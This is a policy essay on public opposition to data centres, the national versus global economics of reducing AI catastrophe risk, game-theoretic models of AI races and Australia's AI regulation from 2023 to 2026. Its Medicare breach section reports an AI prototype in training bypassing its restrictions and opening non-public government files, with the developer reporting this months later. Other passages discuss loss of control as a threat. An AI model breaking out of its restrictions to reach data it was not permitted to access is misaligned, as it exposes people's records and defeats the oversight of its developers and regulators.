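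The best evidence comes from surveys that repeat the same questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months. Over the same period, views of AI's likely effect on the country barely changed, as did the share of people who thought government had done too little to regulate AI. Heavy users of AI were more positive about it but about as likely as others to oppose a data centre nearby.

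These findings are compatible. Dislike of AI may help explain who opposes data centres, while news about water and power explains why opposition has grown so fast. Even objections to AI itself are often about money. In Milltown's survey, 67 per cent of voters cited rising energy bills, and 59 per cent complained that the gains from AI would go mainly to large companies.

Rules on power and water address people's objections more directly than model testing does, but they may not be enough. Masley argues that some of the public's beliefs are wrong. For example, he says politicians have repeated a claim that data centres raised household bills by 267 per cent, when the figure was for a wholesale price at one point on the grid. If he is right, cutting a data centre's actual water use may change few minds. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*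 (2026) found that expected quality of life in the community mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor it measured, including electricity prices.

Developers could also pay for consent. In the Virginia survey, the median person who did not support a local data centre would have changed their mind for a $10,000 tax rebate. Paying that to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. The projects that opponents blocked or delayed in early 2026 were worth about $1.7 billion on average, so the payment would add 14 per cent to the cost of such a project. Many residents would still be opposed, because 22 per cent of non-supporters wanted more than $1 million.

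### Australian opposition

Australians are about as reluctant as Americans to live near a data centre. Conjointly (2026) asked the same questions in both countries in July and found that 20 per cent of Australians and 21 per cent of Americans supported new data centres in their own neighbourhood. Middleton reports that 23 per cent of the 1,562 Australian voters DemosAU (2026) polled in August would be happy to have one built nearby. Cyber Daily's *Most Australians don’t want AI data centres in their neighbourhood, survey finds* (2026) reports that only 16 per cent of respondents to a survey for the software firm Airteam thought nearby communities would receive meaningful benefits.

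This opposition has begun to cost money. In September the property company Goodman Group scrapped a Sydney data centre worth about A$1.2 billion after a public backlash, and another company, NextDC, delayed a project in Melbourne. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* reports that of nearly 600 public submissions on a much larger project west of Brisbane, 595 opposed it or asked for a delay, and two supported it.

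People who objected to the project near Brisbane mostly wrote about water, electricity, noise, roads and housing. But only five objections came in the month before the developer named Anthropic as its main tenant, and the rest came in the eight weeks afterwards. People may have disliked an AI company moving in, or they may have just heard of the project for the first time. Only about a third of the submissions came from people living within 200 kilometres.

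Australia's planned data-centre standards deal with power and water, so they are more likely to prevent this kind of opposition than its duties on frontier developers are. *Pay to play*, from the campaign group Climate Council, reports a poll done for the group in which 82 per cent of Australians wanted data centres to pay for the new renewable energy and storage they need. People who want this rule may still oppose a data centre after the rule passes.

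### When rules seem to have protected a technology

Losing public consent can do economic damage, as it did to nuclear power in Japan and Germany and to crop biotechnology in Europe. Rules seem to have prevented such damage when they addressed what people were worried about. American aviation law addressed the fear of crashing, and Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research addressed the fear that scientists would experiment without restraint. European crop approvals, however, did not address many of the main objections.

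A regulator also has to be willing to refuse companies and able to catch their mistakes. American officials grounded the Fokkers, whereas Japan's regulator was too close to the industry to protect the public or the industry itself. It also helps if the people who carry the risk get something in return. Airline passengers and infertile couples did, but European shoppers had more trouble seeing what they gained from insect-resistant maize.

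Duties on frontier developers only partly meet these conditions. They could prevent the disaster that would do most to turn people against AI, and an independent regulator could enforce them. But they don't address jobs, bills or water, and people don't give a government credit for preventing a bioweapon from being built.

This comparison rests on four old cases that people remember because something dramatic happened. Each technology had strict rules in at least some countries, yet two kept public consent and two lost it, so strictness alone doesn't explain the difference. Conditions that fit four cases are also easy to find once the outcomes are known. A sounder test would be to choose several dozen technologies without regard to how they turned out, record their early rules, and compare what happened to them.

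The car never lost public consent, even though it killed far more Americans than nuclear power did. Americans drove for more than half a century before Congress passed a national vehicle safety law in 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads. A government that waits for a backlash before it regulates AI could therefore allow a great deal of harm.

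## How much global risk one country has reason to prevent

A government that regulates AI before a backlash has to judge how much prevention is worth to its own people. For a global danger such as an engineered pandemic, that depends on what the rule costs, how much it lowers the risk, and how much of the damage would occur in that country.

Suppose a rule costs *c* and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by *d*, and the catastrophe would cause a worldwide loss of *L*. The rule prevents an expected loss of *dL*, so humanity gains if *dL* is greater than *c*. A country that would bear a share *s* of the loss receives only *sdL* of the benefit, so if it pays the whole cost, it gains only if *sdL* is greater than *c*. A rule that costs between *sdL* and *dL* therefore benefits the world as a whole but leaves the country that adopts it worse off.

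The smaller the country, the more rules pass the global test but fail the national one. Australia's 27.5 million people are about one in 300 of the world's population. If a danger threatens everyone equally, an Australian rule against it has to be about 300 times as good value to pass the national test as to pass the global one. An American rule has to be about 25 times as good value. An attack on a country's own hospitals mostly harms that country, so *s* is close to 1 and the two tests give nearly the same result.

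### What Australian lives would justify

Australian officials already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The Office of Impact Analysis's *Value of statistical life* (2026) recommends A$5.9 million per life in 2025 dollars. This is an estimate of what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death, added up over enough people to save one life on average. At that rate, cutting someone's chance of dying by one in 10,000 is worth A$590 to them.

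Cutting the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, would therefore be worth about A$16 billion, counting only Australians alive today. This figure is a little high because A$5.9 million is the value for a young adult with at least 40 years left to live, and the guidance gives lower values for older people. If the benefit came ten years from now, discounting it at 7 per cent a year, the rate in the guidance's worked example, would halve it to about A$8 billion.

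An Australian rule would probably achieve only a small part of such a cut, because the most dangerous models are built elsewhere. If it achieved a thousandth of the cut, it would be worth A$16 million to Australians and, if every life counted equally, about A$4.8 billion to the world. If the rule cost A$100 million, it would fail the national test but easily pass the global one. The global benefit would still be A$1.2 billion if lives were valued at an average of only A$1.5 million worldwide, to allow for poorer countries' lower ability to pay.

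Each Australian has as much to lose from extinction as anyone else, but Australia's national interest differs from humanity's because its own rule can do so little to reduce the risk. This tempts Australia to free-ride, enjoying the safety that others pay for without paying a share. If other countries' rules would achieve the rest of the 0.01-point cut, Australians would get nearly A$16 billion of safety for nothing, and joining in would cost them A$100 million for another A$16 million of safety. But if the other countries reason the same way, Australia saves A$100 million and loses A$16 billion of safety.

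This gives Australia a selfish reason to want a binding agreement, and perhaps to move first. Adopting the rule alone leaves it A$84 million worse off, but it would recover that loss if its example raised the chance of the others acting by about half a percentage point. That seems like a small increase, although nobody has measured whether an Australian law would produce it.

The Office of Impact Analysis advises officials to test their results by varying the cost and the number of lives saved, but not the value of a life. For AI rules, the number of lives saved is far less certain than the cost. Counting only Australian lives, a rule costing A$100 million breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 1.6 million. The calculation can't show whether a rule would achieve this, and no available evidence can distinguish a rule that would from one that would have no effect on the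 risk.

The United States has about 12 times Australia's population and far more influence over frontier developers. Its transport department valued a life at $11.8 million in 2021, which makes a 0.01-percentage-point cut in extinction risk worth about $390 billion to Americans. If American rules could achieve half of that cut, they would be worth about $195 billion to Americans. That half is a guess, as is the thousandth assumed for Australia, but any plausible figures give the United States a much stronger selfish reason than Australia to regulate developers, unless American rules would let a less careful rival take the lead.

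### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this kind of calculation to American policy. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They put the chance of one in the next century at 17 per cent or more, based on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. If that risk is spread evenly over the decades, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying on the roads.

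Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures that includes vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest official American figure, assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade, and discount it at 7 per cent a year. Under these cautious assumptions, the benefit is $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to people already alive. With their preferred guess of a 0.5-point cut and less cautious values for the other assumptions, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

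The weak point in the argument is the estimate that the package would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand versions of the world and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package fails the cost-benefit test if the true cut is below about 0.06 percentage points, which a sceptic could easily believe.

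Most of the money would also be spent on pandemics. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion, which by the same method pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about one in 65,000. This is a strong argument for funding research but a weaker one for binding duties, because their main drawback may be the delay they cause, which the $10 billion doesn't include.

If Australia bought the same US$400 billion package alone, the cost would far exceed the benefit to Australians. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 15,000 Australian lives on average, worth roughly A$46 billion after the same discounting. Shulman and Thornley describe a similar case for the United States, in which a $1 trillion measure with the same effect would be too expensive for the country alone but worth buying for a group of countries that split the bill.

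They also suggest narrowing the gap between the national and global tests by counting what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, as governments sometimes do. The American justice department, for example, has counted the value that people who don't use wheelchairs place on making buildings accessible to those who do. If Australians would each pay A$5 to protect people overseas from AI catastrophes, that would add about A$138 million to the national benefit, enough to cover a rule costing A$100 million. The national calculation would then include humanity's interest, but only as much as voters wanted it to.

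Some philosophers would go further and give overwhelming weight to the loss of all future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could follow that reasoning for long, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They think governments could achieve most of the available safety by funding only measures whose benefits to present people justify the cost.

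### Growth against the risk of extinction

Those calculations assume that safety costs money, but it may also slow economic growth. Jones (2023), a Stanford economist, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for getting richer. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year it is used.

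By American estimates, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent annual risk of losing everything is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption. Since that is less than the 10 per cent gain, the society should use the AI. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the equivalent loss is 12 per cent, and the society should stop using the AI at once.

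As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more to them relative to another dollar, so at some point the society should stop even at the lower risk. When that point comes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Under one common assumption, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. People then continue for 40 years and become 55 times richer, but take a one-in-three risk of extinction. Under another common assumption, well-being has an upper limit, however high income rises. In Jones's main example of this kind, people stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

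Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk worth taking for permanent growth of 10 per cent. It is about 35 per cent under the first assumption, but 4.9 or 1.9 per cent under the two in which extra income loses value faster. Those two figures rise to 29 and 26.5 per cent if AI also halves the death rate. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so a chance of living to 200 can offset a large chance of dying now.

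This is the best economic argument against treating any extinction risk as unacceptable, and it appeals to humanity's interest as much as to any country's. But Jones invented the annual risks to show how the trade-off works. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, and he leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first, which is what most safety rules aim to do. If a year's delay removed half the risk, people could still have nearly all the growth and cures.

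Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from extra income and so may accept larger gambles than rich people. India's national interest could therefore favour faster AI development than Australia's, even if both governments agreed about the risk. A country's interest also depends on its share of the gains. In Jones's first example, a country whose growth reached only 5 per cent, because most of the profits went abroad, would be accepting a risk equivalent to a 6 per cent loss. It should want everyone to stop, while the country that owned the AI companies should want to continue. Countries that mainly buy foreign AI could be among those with reason to want a stop.

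In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much safety is worth. He starts with Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those it infected and led the United States to give up about 4 per cent of its national income. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's average income.

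In his main case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years, half of which money could remove. Spending a total of one year's national income would remove half of the removable risk. The best choice for Americans is then to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones repeated the calculation ten million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs, even though he gave no weight to future generations.

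One per cent of American national income is about $300 billion a year, while the government gives its AI testing body about $10 million. Other agencies and companies also spend money on safety, but nowhere near $300 billion. But in a third of Jones's runs, the right amount to spend was zero, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. His figures for how well spending works are guesses, as he acknowledges by varying them widely, and however much is spent, safety research can't grow faster than people can learn to do it.

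A small country acting alone usually has no selfish reason to spend money on reducing a global risk. By Jones's rough test, spending is worthwhile only if the amount it lowers the risk, multiplied by what people would pay to remove the risk, is more than 1. In his main case, the result for the United States is 3. Australia's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's, so spending the same share of its income would reduce the risk by less than a tenth as much, and its result would be below 0.3. Australia would therefore have no selfish reason to spend anything, even if Australians valued their lives as highly as Americans do, unless it could count on others to contribute.

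### When racing pays

When two countries can both build dangerous AI, each can reduce the risk a good deal by being careful, but doing so may let the other win.

Suppose two countries each get a result worth *C* if both are cautious. A country that races against a cautious rival gets a result worth *W*, unless it causes a catastrophe, which has probability *q* and leaves everyone with nothing. Racing is worth (1 − *q*)*W* on average, so it is better for that country than caution when *q* is below 1 − *C*/*W*. If *C* is 6 and *W* is 10, this threshold is 40 per cent, so a government could accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe and still be acting in its own interest.

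Once the rival is racing, a cautious country still faces the risk that the rival causes a catastrophe, and it comes second if the rival doesn't. Suppose that winning is worth 10, coming second 2 and a catastrophe 0, and that a country which joins the race has an even chance of winning. If the rival's racing alone carries a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, staying cautious is worth 1 on average. Joining is worth more unless it raises the combined risk above 83 per cent. A country that would never have started the race may therefore have reason to join it.

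The table compares two levels of risk, and assumes that a second racer adds 20 percentage points to the danger.

| What the countries do | Value to a country if one racer carries a 30% risk | Value if one racer carries a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 6 | 6 |
| It races, the rival is cautious | 7 | 5 |
| It is cautious, the rival races | 1.4 | 1 |
| Both race | 3 | 1.8 |

At 30 per cent, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and each ends up with 3, when it could have had 6 if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side has reason to break a promise of caution, so an agreement needs penalties or some other way to change what racing is worth. At 50 per cent, each country prefers caution if the other is cautious and racing if the other races. This is a trust dilemma, in which a promise can be enough if both sides believe it.

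On these figures, better safety techniques could also make the world more dangerous. Cutting a single racer's risk from 50 to 30 per cent turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that had been holding back might then both race, with a combined risk of 50 per cent. A safety rule that binds both countries avoids this, because neither can use the improvement to go faster.

In both columns, the two countries together do best when both are cautious. At the lower risk, a lone racer gains 1 while its rival loses 4.6, and these figures exclude the effects on everyone else. Australians, for example, would share in the catastrophe without having had a chance of winning the race. Humanity therefore has reason to want caution even at risks well below the level at which racing stops benefiting the racers, unless one side's victory would be very bad for the rest of the world, as those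 who fear a Chinese lead believe.

### How competition lowers safety

Competitors can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

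When a team cuts safety a little, it becomes a little more likely to win, but its win also becomes a little more likely to end in disaster. Teams keep cutting until these two effects balance. How far they go depends on the number of teams (*n*), on how much ability matters compared with taking risks (*µ*), and on how much they would hate to see another team succeed, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity (*e*). Enmity runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

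If no team knows its own ability or any other team's, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* equal to 1, the chance is 50 per cent. Increasing the number of teams to five raises it to 80 per cent, while keeping two teams and halving their enmity reduces it to zero. National rules can't easily make the United States and China trust each other, but they can stop a country's own companies from undercutting one another on safety.

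If the two teams in the race learn how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows its lead is small cuts its precautions to protect it. This is a problem for anyone who wants governments to exchange test results. The problem is smaller if governments share methods for finding faults, or evidence about whether each side is keeping its promises, than if they publish exactly how far ahead each side is.

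The model leaves out most of what governments do, such as passing laws, making threats and slowing down after a near miss. The figures of 50, 67 and 80 per cent also assume full enmity, meaning that each team considers a disaster no worse than a rival's success. Most people would presumably rather live under a rival's influence than die, and the model gives lower risks for teams with that preference.

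### Whether racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind a race for superintelligence and argue that these assumptions are reasons not to race. Advocates of an American race assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. They also assume that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

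If that is so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories while there was still time to stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on Katzke and Futerman's work, warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it. If the project succeeded, the few people running it would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China, which could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

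Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and holding back alone 0. A country with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think inspections could be enough even if they were far from perfect.

That result depends heavily on the payoffs, which are illustrative. With the table's figures for a 50 per cent risk, a country needs to be at least 44 per cent confident that its rival will be cautious before caution is the better choice. At 30 per cent risk no amount of confidence is enough, because racing pays even against a rival that is certain to be cautious. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also rejects the common argument that a country must build dangerous AI because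 otherwise somebody else will. But the race has no single structure, since that depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing is and how much it fears losing.

Katzke and Futerman show how a government that fears losing could choose to race despite knowing the danger. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If Washington considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build. But if China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the risk of extinction would be 2 per cent if the United States held back, compared with 10 per cent if it went ahead. People in other countries would face a fifth of the extinction risk if the United States held back, even though its government would be right, by its own standards, that building served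 its interest.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be before caution serves a country's interest. They model two countries that can race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, or pause. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe to do more harm than winning does good. Their formulas give two thresholds when the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about what it takes to succeed. Both countries race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only if it expects the other to. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

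If the loser still gets 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A credible promise to share AI's benefits can therefore make caution more attractive to a rival, even if models become no safer.

A clear lead can make the leading country more careful and its rival less careful. A leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning if both countries behave alike should pause, even if its rival races, once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The country behind shouldn't pause until that ratio reaches 3.6, because racing is its only real chance of catching up. This partly supports Americans who say that a lead lets their country be more cautious, but it also means that keeping China well behind could make Chinese developers less careful.

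Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger, so a pause may soon suit both sides. Their evidence is mainly open letters, opinion polls, and the safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024. Concern has grown since then, but Trump still opposes global rules, and a government can worry more about AI while becoming more afraid of losing the race. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the model's simplifications. It has only two countries, they choose only once, the race ends when one wins, and each country acts as a single rational person who faces no elections.

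Two models from RAND, an American research organisation, drop some of these simplifications. Roussel and colleagues report that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, allows for what countries earn from AI along the way and for different beliefs about when the most powerful systems will arrive. Those earnings make it more costly to stop, even for a country that doesn't expect to win. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of powerful models, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

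A practical objection is that countries may be unable to check on each other. Deakin University researcher Muhammad Amir argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that inspectors can examine a nuclear plant's centrifuges but can't inspect an AI model in the same way. Katzke and Futerman argue, however, that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI.

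The second part of that answer is now less convincing because companies use their commercial models to help build the next ones. Katzke and Futerman themselves warned that control would become harder if developers learned to train superintelligence with less computing power or across many sites. Inspectors would now need some access to what runs inside the data centres, which countries are more likely to refuse because it could expose military and commercial secrets.

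Amir would start with restraints that benefit a country even if its rival ignores them. A military that requires a person to authorise lethal force protects itself from its own systems' mistakes, and a crisis line helps rivals that don't trust each other avoid a war neither wants. But these restraints do little to limit the training of dangerous models, where a country that slows down alone may bear most of the burden and receive only part of the benefit.

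## Australia from 2023 to 2026, and what a country without frontier developers can enforce

No frontier developer trains its models in Australia, so the government can't directly slow a dangerous training run. But it can decide who does business in the country and on what terms. In three years it proposed binding AI rules, dropped them, and then announced a different set aimed at frontier companies.

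### Guardrails proposed and dropped

In 2023 Ed Husic, the industry minister and a former union leader, published the discussion paper *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. Middleton writes that everyone in government was acutely aware of how Robodebt had affected public feeling about automated decisions. The same year, Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety.

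Husic's September 2024 paper proposed ten mandatory guardrails for general-purpose models and high-risk uses of AI. They included testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions that affected them. The government could write them into existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law that existing laws would follow, or pass a single act for the whole economy. A Senate committee chaired by Labor's Tony Sheldon recommended the single act that November, in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024). With an election coming, the government put off its decision.

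Labor won the election in May 2025, but Husic lost his job because of factional politics. Tim Ayres replaced him, and Charlton took responsibility for AI. In its interim report that July, the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause the guardrails and look for gaps in existing law. The commission kept to that view in its final report, which treats technology-specific rules as a last resort.

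The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 contained no mandatory guardrails. In *Australia full speed ahead on AI train*, Goldenfein, Weatherall and Parker called this a "major reversal". The plan relied on existing laws and a new A$30 million AI Safety Institute. Husic had promised such an institute at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a year later Australia was the only signatory that had not delivered, according to the campaigners' release from EIN Presswire.

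The commission's advice and the change of ministers explain why the government dropped the guardrails better than evidence about public trust does. So does the pace of AI in 2025, when a new Chinese model intensified competition among American companies. On Charlton's reasoning, the evidence about trust was an argument for keeping the guardrails, since days before the 2025 election the Melbourne survey had put Australians among the least trusting people in the world. Charlton met frontier companies in Seattle and San Francisco that August, but the timing of a trip is weak evidence that lobbying decided the matter.

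### Albanese's speech of July 2026

By mid-2026 ministers were under pressure from several directions. AI companies wanted land, power and changes to copyright law, and state governments were competing to attract them. Unions wanted protection for workers and artists, and the Labor Party's New South Wales branch and then its national body had agreed to set up a taskforce on fair AI. Ministers could also see Americans protesting against data centres, and in June the United States had cut off foreigners' access to some of Anthropic's models. Middleton also names Pope Leo's May encyclical on AI and human dignity as an influence, and Albanese has cited it repeatedly.

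On 15 July Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI and set up an Office of AI in his department. The standards would turn the government's existing expectations of data centre developers into law, and require large new centres to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. Artists would control whether AI companies could train on their work, and at what price. He took confidence from Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, which he said more than 20 countries had copied or were copying.

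Albanese said Australia could set the terms of AI's social licence. The standards he described addressed complaints from unions, artists and people living near data centres. He said little about frontier risks and did not mention any duty to test models or report incidents. The June cut-off probably explains why he talked so much about not depending on others.

### The Medicare breach

That June, without the government's knowledge, an OpenAI prototype still in training had bypassed its restrictions and opened non-public files behind an old Medicare statistics portal. Other federal and state data stores were also affected, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. OpenAI did not report this until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

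Abigail Bradshaw, who runs Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, told a parliamentary hearing that the agency was learning about escaped AI agents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations" (Information Age, *'Matter of urgency'*).

A cross-party parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies that train models in Australia to give security agencies early access to those models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to the committee and said the company would support a compulsory reporting scheme.

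The government announced its regulator and six duties on 10 November, about seven weeks after the breach became public. It had taken 15 months to propose the 2024 guardrails and then drop them. Piper Alderman found that each duty reflects a recommendation in the committee's letter.

The breach clearly influenced Australian policy. The standards bill was already in preparation, though, and by mid-October the government had said it would cover frontier models as well as data centres, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The breach probably affected what went into the law more than whether there would be one. Low trust in AI may have persuaded ministers that rules would be popular, but it can't explain the timing, because Australians distrusted AI just as much when the government dropped the guardrails.

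### The six duties and what is undecided

Under the plan, a frontier company would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of developing and deploying its models;
2. identify and manage serious risks from them;
3. allow independent evaluation of them;
4. notify the Australian government of incidents rapidly;
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

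The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age, and the new regulator would impose penalties.

The government hasn't said which companies the duties would cover. A revenue threshold is easy to apply but would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells little. A threshold based on computing power would miss a dangerous model trained cheaply. A threshold based on what a model can do is the most closely tied to the danger, but officials may have to test a model to find out whether the law lets them test it.

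It also has not said what makes a risk "serious", how fast "rapidly" is, how large the penalties are, or whether directors could be personally liable. It is unclear, too, whether companies will get "limited use" protection, which restricts how regulators can use what a company reports against it. Without that protection, a company's lawyers may advise it to report as little as possible, but too much protection could let a company escape punishment by confessing. The parliamentary committee proposes letting regulators impose penalties based only on evidence they find independently.

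The committee's final report in late November made 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a laboratory. Companies that train abroad could meet the same requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. The government has not committed to either idea, and on 2 December the six duties were still proposals. In July, Albanese was aiming to bring the standards bill to Parliament early in 2027.

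Parliament has passed a different law, the Digital Duty of Care Act. It requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm to users, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue, according to WSOC-TV's *Australia passes online safety law*. The Act mostly concerns everyday harms. The opposition leader has promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election, so companies are less certain about the rules than the government would like.

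### What Australia can withhold

The six duties would apply to frontier companies that "wish to operate in Australia", so they could cover what those companies do in California. A rule about products would have missed the prototype that broke into the Medicare portal, because it wasn't on sale anywhere. The duties still couldn't cover a laboratory that has no Australian business and posts its model online for anyone to download.

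Access to the Australian market is probably enough to enforce duties that cost little. To use invented figures, suppose a developer earns A$300 million a year in profit from Australian customers. It would accept a duty costing A$10 million a year, especially if it already did most of the work for California. But if Australia demanded a change that delayed a model's worldwide release and lost the developer A$1 billion a year to rivals, leaving Australia would be cheaper. If ten similar countries demanded the same change, A$3 billion a year would be at stake, and the developer would probably comply. A middle power therefore has more to gain from copying other countries' demands than from inventing its own.

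A developer could also stay in Australia but release its new models there late. In 2024, Meta and Apple both held AI products back from the European Union, which has about 16 times as many people as Australia, and blamed EU regulation. Their complaints were about privacy and competition law, not safety testing. If a release were delayed, Australians would go without the model in the meantime, and no one else would be safer.

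Very large fines don't remove this limit, because a company can leave to avoid future ones. Fines work better against a company that has valuable assets in the country, such as a data centre.

In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Merchant (2026) thinks that data centres used to answer users' questions give Australia little bargaining power. American cloud companies have disclosed commitments of about US$36.2 billion in India, US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$16.5 billion in Australia, and they are also building in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. A company that dislikes Australia's terms has many other places to build.

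Sites for training frontier models are harder to find. They need a lot of power, and in Virginia a new data centre can wait four to seven years for a grid connection. They also need a host country that the US government trusts with dangerous capabilities no one fully understands yet. Australia has land, sun and a long record of hosting secret American facilities such as Pine Gap. Merchant sees Canada as its closest competitor. Australia is one of a handful of countries Anthropic is considering for a second training site, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

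Albanese says Australia must set its terms before companies build. Afterwards, the government has jobs and tax revenue to lose, and changing the terms would frighten the next investor. But the company also has more to lose once it has spent billions on a site it can't move. The best arrangement for Australia is therefore a condition that the company accepts while the government can still refuse permission, and that the government enforces after the company has built. The committee's proposals to license large data centres and to require early access to models trained in Australia would both work this way.

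Supporters of hosting expect it to give Australia a say in safety. Ayres said it would let the country "better shape safety", and The Strategist's *Stability, alliances and renewables* claims "at least some strategic leverage" over global norms. The more modest claim of some leverage is easier to believe, because an inspector can visit a training site near Brisbane more easily than one in Texas. But a developer with sites in both places can run its most controversial work in Texas.

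The government has also weakened its own bargaining position. Its September consultation paper, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), says "we cannot afford to forgo data centre investment", so developers can infer that a threat to refuse them isn't very serious. New South Wales has weakened that position further by offering fast approvals, as have Queensland and the Northern Territory by resisting a requirement to run data centres entirely on renewable power. Developers can make states and territories compete to offer easier terms unless the national standards bind them all.

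Copyright may be Australia's best source of leverage, since frontier companies call the current law a barrier to training there. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed the government in September to rethink its position, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic push Australia for ‘conditional’ AI training approval* (2026). Ministers could relax the law in return for stronger safety commitments. But that would harm writers and musicians, and Albanese has told them that using their work without their control is theft.

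### What others can withhold from Australia

In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by suspending them for everyone. Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, so a country without it could be slower to fix its own systems. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, but it received no exemption until Trump eased the ban.

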